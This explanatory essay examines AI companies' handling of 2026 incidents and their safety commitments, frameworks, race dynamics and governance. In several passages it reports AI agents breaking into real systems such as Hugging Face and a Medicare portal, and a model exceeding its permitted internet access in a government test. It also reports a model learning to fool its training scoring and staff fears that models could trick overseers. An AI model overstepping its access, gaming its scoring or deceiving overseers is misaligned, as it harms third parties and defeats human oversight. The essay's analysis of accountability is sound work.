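Anthropic's competence was poor in a different way from OpenAI's. OpenAI didn't act on the warnings it had, while Anthropic had the evidence in its files for months and didn't look at it. Anthropic deserves more credit for its honesty. The victims it contacted hadn't known about the incidents, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time, and it later retracted an explanation that had suited it. But it had used that explanation to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's before doing the work to support it. It also went looking only after a rival's disclosure had made such incidents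 front-page news, when an admission was less damaging than it would have been in April.

### Noticing and telling

Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during tests before release. This shows that Meta's containment failed. Meta disclosed the failure, but we can tell little from the admission alone about how promptly or fully it did so.

A government evaluator of frontier models has also lost control of a test. In July the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and according to Anthropic, the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute reported the incident itself on 4 August, which speaks well of its honesty. The incident reflects less well on its competence, because the model went beyond its permission even though the institute had the advantage of knowing that the connection was open.

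On 18 June, AI agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received no notice until 10 September, so it could not respond for 84 days. The developer may have noticed late, which would be a failure of competence, or known and waited, which would be a failure of honesty.

| Case (all 2026) | Happened | Developer knew | Told those affected | Public learned |
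|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part) |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one victim was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | July | – | – | 4 August |
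| Meta's models | – | – | – | By 8 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – |

Where all the dates are available, they suggest, taken at face value, that companies are slow to discover incidents but fairly quick to tell people once they know. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its agents were responsible, and told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find its April incident, then three days to send out notices. It took at least six months to discover the January case.

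The table's dates for when a developer "knew" come from the developers themselves and depend on whose knowledge counts. Some OpenAI staff knew in late May that agents were getting onto the internet, but not that the agents would attack anyone. The table also leaves out any incident that a company found and kept to itself. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that if OpenAI or Anthropic had stayed silent, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or forced the company to disclose them. They support a bill to license outside verifiers, so they have a reason to argue this. Their claim appears right for Anthropic but seems too strong for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had caught the intruders and had a lead on where they came from.

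### What the companies gave up

Commitment is harder to judge from the incidents alone, but the pauses and delays around them are more favourable evidence. After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models are scored on tasks, for its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra and moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI says these steps came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

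In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Weeks earlier OpenAI had announced a 0% rate for the preceding model, Astra, on a test of much the same fault, so the good result had not carried over to the successor. OpenAI still acted on the bad result, even though the product was nearly ready to sell.

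Anthropic had given up training time and product work for safety before the July discoveries. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool its scoring. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features for a time. By early summer most of the teams had met their targets and could return to normal work. But Anthropic concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its models were breaking into other companies.

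After July, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also makes a new model wait 14 days before it may help to build the next one. The law that Amodei proposes might set the corresponding wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams. If safety requires a wait of two or three months, then 14 days looks more like what one company is willing to accept while its rivals make no concessions.

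It isn't always clear that a hold is a sacrifice. OpenAI's agents had taken control of part of its infrastructure, and a company in that position has to stop and repair its systems whether or not it cares about anyone else. Similarly, the newsletter thezvi says that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that are hard to see from outside. OpenAI's shelved release and delayed pretraining are better evidence of commitment than the repairs, because the company could more easily have gone ahead with both.

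Outsiders can check these holds only in part. Customers can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not for sale, but not why. A delay to pretraining is almost impossible to detect from outside, since only Anthropic knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a paused training task has restarted, or whether a company has used the time to improve its safeguards or to prepare for a bigger run.

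Employees can see more, and in late November the press reported that staff had doubts about releasing some internal models. Common Dreams reported warnings from industry employees who feared that the newest models were becoming too powerful to control and could "trick" the people overseeing them. It mentioned these warnings only in passing and named nobody, so they are weak evidence about any particular model. If the reporting is right, though, they suggest that a company's decision to release a model may hide disagreement among the people who know it best.

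Even a sincere and expensive pause shows only what a company would give up on one occasion. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all just admitted to break-ins, regulators were asking questions, and a pause was relatively easy to explain to investors. A company losing customers to a rival with a better model may decide not to pause, and it faces no penalty for that choice. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that its largest training run remained on hold. By its own later account, it restarted the run on 28 August, and it may have had good reasons, but it did not need anyone else's agreement to do so.

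In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on Anthropic noticing the danger, and in 2026 the company took months to notice that its models were breaking into real businesses. Amodei also writes, in a line thezvi quotes from the same essay, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

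## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

AI companies had been signing safety promises for more than three years when Amodei warned against relying on self-regulation. Some of these promises are specific enough to compare with what the companies did next. Such promises are useful evidence of commitment because the companies wrote them before knowing what they would have to give up to keep them.

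### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights, which a thief could copy and use to run the model without its maker's safeguards. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

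Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

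The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. On securing model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

A company got a zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public document showing that it had done what it promised. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would therefore score the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and there can be good reasons to keep quiet about security. The 17% score for model weights reflects how little outsiders can find out about their protection, which may be much better than the score suggests. But companies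 don't have to keep everything secret, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security measures that the researchers looked for.

The scores can also be too generous. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but many passed only because they don't make such models. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, and they question whether such vague promises mean much.

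Public reporting is a fairer test because the companies promised to publish this information, so failing to disclose it breaks the promise. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. But even OpenAI lost points for its reporting on its model's limitations and suitable uses.

A company could also keep to the wording of a promise but miss its purpose. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised to reward people who reported flaws, for example, but Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether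 their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which it considered a possible precursor to self-copying.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69% in the study and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the companies with the best scores may have already been doing what they promised.

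### The Seoul promise and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the major American AI companies made a more definite promise to world leaders, which Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as a promise to maintain safety frameworks and stick to them. She writes for the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter ones.

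Most of those companies kept the first half of this promise. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI also published one that month, but it consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

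Wildeford argues that these voluntary promises are a normal early stage of regulation, since airlines adopted safety standards themselves before governments made them compulsory. The AI companies' frameworks also seem to have contributed to regulation, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them. But Wildeford worries that AI may move too fast for compulsory rules to arrive in time.

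AI companies have found it harder to follow their safety frameworks than to publish them, and xAI is the clearest example. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do. The exception might have been defensible if xAI had written it into the framework beforehand, but it looks like a broken promise because xAI made it after a bad result.

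OpenAI's case is more debatable. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

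Even on OpenAI's reading, the company might not notice when the safeguards were required, because it said it had no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy. Its agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, which shows that the danger was not remote.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems, without publishing a safety report for it. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, Google said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher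 infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If the further tests were adequate, Google kept its promise to evaluate, but during the week between the two releases the public had only Google's word for that.

Testing can also come too late to protect people inside a company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reports that OpenAI said some outside testing finished only after a period of "broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, so the others may do no better. The order matters because unreleased models did much of the damage in the incidents of 2026.

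### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the strictest of the frameworks, and its revision has drawn the most criticism. Under the original policy's "AI Safety Levels", Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pledge as covering both the development and deployment of models.

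Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does commit to staying in line with them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

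What Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself differ most where the danger is greatest. One threshold covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic thinks a developer with such a model should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to attempt ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. It adds that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by itself. Its earlier policy left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined, so Anthropic had in effect promised to stop until it worked them out, whereas it now promises to try hard.

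Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Some safeguards may be impossible for any company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

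Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing the pledge is about competition. It argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the result could be "a world that is less safe". This could well be true, but Anthropic also admits that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before the pledge had been tested.

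Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether the company broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for revising the policy points out that the company could always change it, and had warned that it might if rivals didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

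The insider is right about the text, so "changed" is a fairer description than "broken". But if Anthropic could always withdraw the pledge when rivals failed to match it, the pledge was never a credible commitment, because the company could escape it just when a pause would hurt it most. People who trusted the pledge were mostly assuming a stronger promise than the text made.

Some of these promises have still had value. Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025, and says the policy led it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It could also have defined the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it chose to admit the problem instead. The new version of the policy requires Anthropic to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders can check these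 duties more easily than the old ones. But Anthropic describes its new safety targets as public goals and "not hard commitments", and it said in February that its models did not yet require the outside review.

Gallagher also complains that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with a Californian law requiring safety frameworks, just before the requirement took effect. Only vague promises were therefore legally binding, and the detailed ones were voluntary. Anthropic has also kept changing the voluntary policy, and lists further versions that took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its promises must first work out which version was in force.

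In 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers describes this as leaving "room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". The clause has some justification, because if criminals can already use a rival's dangerous model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's may inconvenience customers without protecting many people. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards. The clause also makes OpenAI's promise hard to evaluate in advance, because the requirements that apply will depend on what its competitors do.

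The same reviewer found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments. Wildeford notes that in early 2025 Google also dropped its 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation.

### What the newest scorecard measures

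The Future of Life Institute published its latest scorecard in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, and the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral an F. Mistral and the three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) had no published safety framework. No company got higher than a D+ for preparing for a loss of control over very advanced AI.

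These grades measure companies' practices against the reviewers' own standards, not whether the companies kept their promises. A company could therefore get an F without having promised anything, or a B for an admirable policy that it later withdrew. The standards are also demanding. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers add their own controls.

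A more serious limitation is that the institute relies mostly on public information and says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Some of the year's break-ins had already happened, but the reviewers couldn't have known about them, and they ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. They may well have been right that its published evaluations were the broadest. But the companies with the best documents were also the ones that lost control of their agents that year, so a good grade for disclosure is weak evidence that a company can control its models.

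For most of the promises, then, the answer depends on what exactly the company said it would do:

| Promise | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities publicly (2023) | 16 companies | Kept |
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Major American developers | Mostly kept, though xAI's full version was six months late |
| Apply stricter safeguards against weapons misuse | Anthropic | Kept from May 2025, by its own account |
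| Don't deploy a model that lies over half the time on a set test | xAI | Broken, unless one accepts its exception for coding models |
| Add misalignment safeguards to a model with high cyber capability | OpenAI | Disputed |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | Weakened or withdrawn |
| Evaluate a model again after a large improvement | Google | Google says it did, but outsiders can't check |
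| Protect model weights (2023) | 16 companies | Outsiders mostly can't check |

AI companies have been best at keeping promises to publish documents, partly because these are easy to keep and partly because everyone can see when a document is missing. The promise to pause would have been the hardest to keep, and it was the one that several companies weakened.

### The White House Accord

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

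1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, particularly around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

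The third and fourth layers go beyond what the companies promised in 2023, when nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. They also address a gap found by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who reported that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. The National Law Review compares the design to risk management at banks and public companies, where management is not the only judge of its own controls. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step".

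The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. It also doesn't define who counts as independent or give the government any say in choosing the auditor, so a company can pick and pay its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

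Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies making them, and let the public verify what those companies do. They suggested, for example, that each company report on its actions six months after signing. The accord suits its signatories reasonably well, because it is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it is imprecise and has no provision for public verification.

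One of the accord's promises may also be impossible to keep with certainty. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the requirement that each company "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Three of the signatories had recently admitted to break-ins of this kind, and none of them can honestly rule out another. A promise to report every break-in within a fixed number of days would have been more useful, since outsiders could sometimes catch a company that broke it.

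Suppose an auditor finds, just before a company launches a new model, that the company's monitoring misses a certain kind of attack. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. If the committee lets the launch go ahead and postpones the repair, it may not have broken the accord, which sets no deadline for repairs and doesn't require the company to delay a release. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law "over time". Until that happens, the public may learn of the auditor's warning only if the company publishes it or an employee leaks it.

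## Why do sincere promises weaken, and can a company bind itself?

A company can break a promise that it meant to keep. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how this happens in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper about government policy. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect houses there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is to build the dams, because a flood would now ruin the homeowners. People can see this coming, so they ignore the announcement. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, which means that it is the best plan when it is announced but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if the planner's values haven't changed.

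A promise to pause AI development has the same problem. The company benefits immediately, because the promise attracts researchers who worry about safety and gives lawmakers a reason to hold off. It has to make the sacrifice later, when it has a dangerous model and a rival close behind. By then the researchers have joined, and keeping the promise won't bring those benefits a second time. Breaking its word would still damage the company's reputation, but that may hurt it less than losing the lead. Anthropic dropped its own pledge before it faced that choice.

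Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow to change and simple enough for anyone to notice a breach. They suggested that Congress could legislate economic policy rules that took effect only after two years. An AI company could similarly declare that any loosening of its safety framework will take effect only after a year. But somebody would have to stop the company from abolishing the delay.

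### Two companies and a race

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose companies A and B can each be cautious for the next year or race ahead, and that the numbers below measure how good each result is for each company, including its share of any disaster.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

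Companies A and B both prefer mutual caution, which gives them 6 each, to a race, which gives them 3 each. But if B is cautious, A can get 8 instead of 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and only 1 by staying cautious. The same is true for B, so each company does better by racing whatever the other does. They end up with 3 each, even if both sincerely promised caution.

A penalty of 3 for racing would change this. Racing against a cautious rival would then bring 5 instead of 8, less than the 6 for caution, and racing against a racing rival would bring 0, less than the 1 for caution. Any penalty above 2 has this effect if the companies are sure they will face it.

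Being able to see reliably what a rival is doing can keep companies cautious even without a penalty. Suppose the companies earn these amounts evenly over the year, and B will start racing as soon as it notices that A has. A earns at the high rate until B notices, and at the low rate afterwards. If B takes 7.2 months to notice, A ends the year with 6, the same as if both had stayed cautious. A therefore gains by racing from the start of the year only if it can hide the racing for longer than that. This gives little protection when a company is close to winning for good. If it expects to win within a month and its rival will take two months to notice, it has little reason to hold back.

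### More companies and closer races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each company has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everybody. A company values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the company considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

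Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is also the runner-up's chance of winning safely. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). It will therefore overtake if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

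With more companies, the average gap between the best two is smaller. This version of the model gives the figures in the table if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Companies | Chance of disaster if a rival's win is a tenth as bad as disaster | If half as bad | If equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 38% | 82% | 91% |

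These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and that safety work never improves the product. Real companies release many models, and customers do pay for reliability. But the directions of the effects are plausible, including the strong effect of enmity. In the model, two companies that don't much mind losing to each other are safer than ten such companies, and much safer than two that hate each other. This is worrying for the AI industry, where one leading company was founded by people who left another because they distrusted its approach to safety.

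Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises as companies learn more about each other's capabilities. This is consistent with the benefit of a reliable view of the rival, because the two results concern different information. Knowing that B is keeping its safety promises helps A, which can then keep its own with less risk of falling behind. Learning only that B is two months behind gives A a reason to hurry. A scheme for monitoring AI companies would ideally reveal more about their precautions than about how close their capabilities are, although in practice an inspector will see both.

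### The race to the top

Amodei's case for building frontier models depends on competition also having good effects. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that several groups can build it. In his view, a careful company at the frontier can develop safety methods and publish them for others to copy. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which puts pressure on other companies to match those practices. Its published analyses of the risks help the public oversee the industry. If all this works, AI will be less dangerous than if Anthropic had never existed. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

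His main evidence comes from hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job, in which case rivals will overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

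In the two-company example, Amodei's claim means that caution earns a reward, and a reward of more than 2 would work as well as a penalty of more than 2 for racing. The claim is believable for practices that cost little compared with the staff and customers they attract. Other companies published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Pausing costs far more. Promises to pause spread for a while, but several companies then weakened or withdrew theirs, so companies can also copy each other in lowering their standards.

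The main objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race it hopes to improve. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the strategy works better for a leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a bad bargain if the best current practices are still woefully inadequate. He also points out, as Amodei concedes, that a company can improve its rivals' practices without being in the lead, though it has less influence.

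The commercial record gives the objection some support. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been closely matched since 2023, and that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the registration statement for its public share offering, Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, as the core of its business plan. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company claimed that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Anthropic may be right, but a company that makes this claim is poorly placed to slow its rivals by example.

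Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Google and OpenAI would presumably still have competed, so Anthropic didn't start the race, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model a third company raises the danger unless something offsets it. Amodei argues that one company's safety work can make safety easier for everyone, an offset the model doesn't include. His argument is good for work that is easy to copy, such as published methods. It is weaker on the pace of development, and he seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since he now wants laws that limit that pace.

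It is also unclear when Anthropic would leave the race. Amodei has promised to stop if AI can't be built safely, but *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no clear account of how the company would decide to halt.

### Nonprofit control

Companies have tried to deal with this by giving some power to people who don't profit from racing. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors, but it capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

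On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that venture capitalists also applied pressure and that the staff held valuable equity. Altman returned as chief executive five days later. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

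In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments must regulate AI. Their successors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, disputed their account, citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the episode didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous product. But the board couldn't make Altman's dismissal last a week, even though its legal right to dismiss him was undisputed. Staff and investors reversed the decision without a vote by threatening to leave, and the staff risked little because Microsoft was ready to hire them.

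In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 both allowed OpenAI to turn the business into an ordinary for-profit company with a public benefit purpose, on conditions that included these:

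- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

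The Foundation kept a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. OpenAI's leaders can't quietly undo this arrangement, as they might have undone an internal rule, because two public officials can take them to court. But those officials are politicians with limited staff and many other cases, so they could decide not to. The conditions also don't prevent another walkout. If the safety committee stopped a valuable release, employees and investors could respond as they did in 2023.

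### Public benefit status

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to its shareholders, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose.

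This protects a cautious board, because shareholders would find it harder to sue over lost profits. It does much less to force caution on a reluctant one. Courts generally accept the balance that informed and disinterested directors have struck, and only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so a member of the public whom the company has endangered cannot. Shareholders can also abolish the status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more. The main deterrent is embarrassment, which would be considerable for a company that has built its reputation on benefiting humanity.

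### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and tried to design a more stable form of governance. The trustees of their Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust elects some of its directors through a special share with no economic value. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the Trust began with one of five board seats and was due to gain a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important decisions. Anthropic says it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

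The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace the directors it elects, and they can try to dismiss him. In 2023 TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the Trust. She thought a crisis like OpenAI's was still possible there. Anthropic's top lawyer had been telling worried investors and clients the opposite. A trust that could never remove a popular chief executive would reassure customers but would not be much of a check on him.

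By October 2026 the Trust was entitled to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant. The chief executive broke any tie, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so the Trust's three directors couldn't outvote the other three, two of whom were Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. This weakness was partly the Trust's own doing, because it could have filled the seat.

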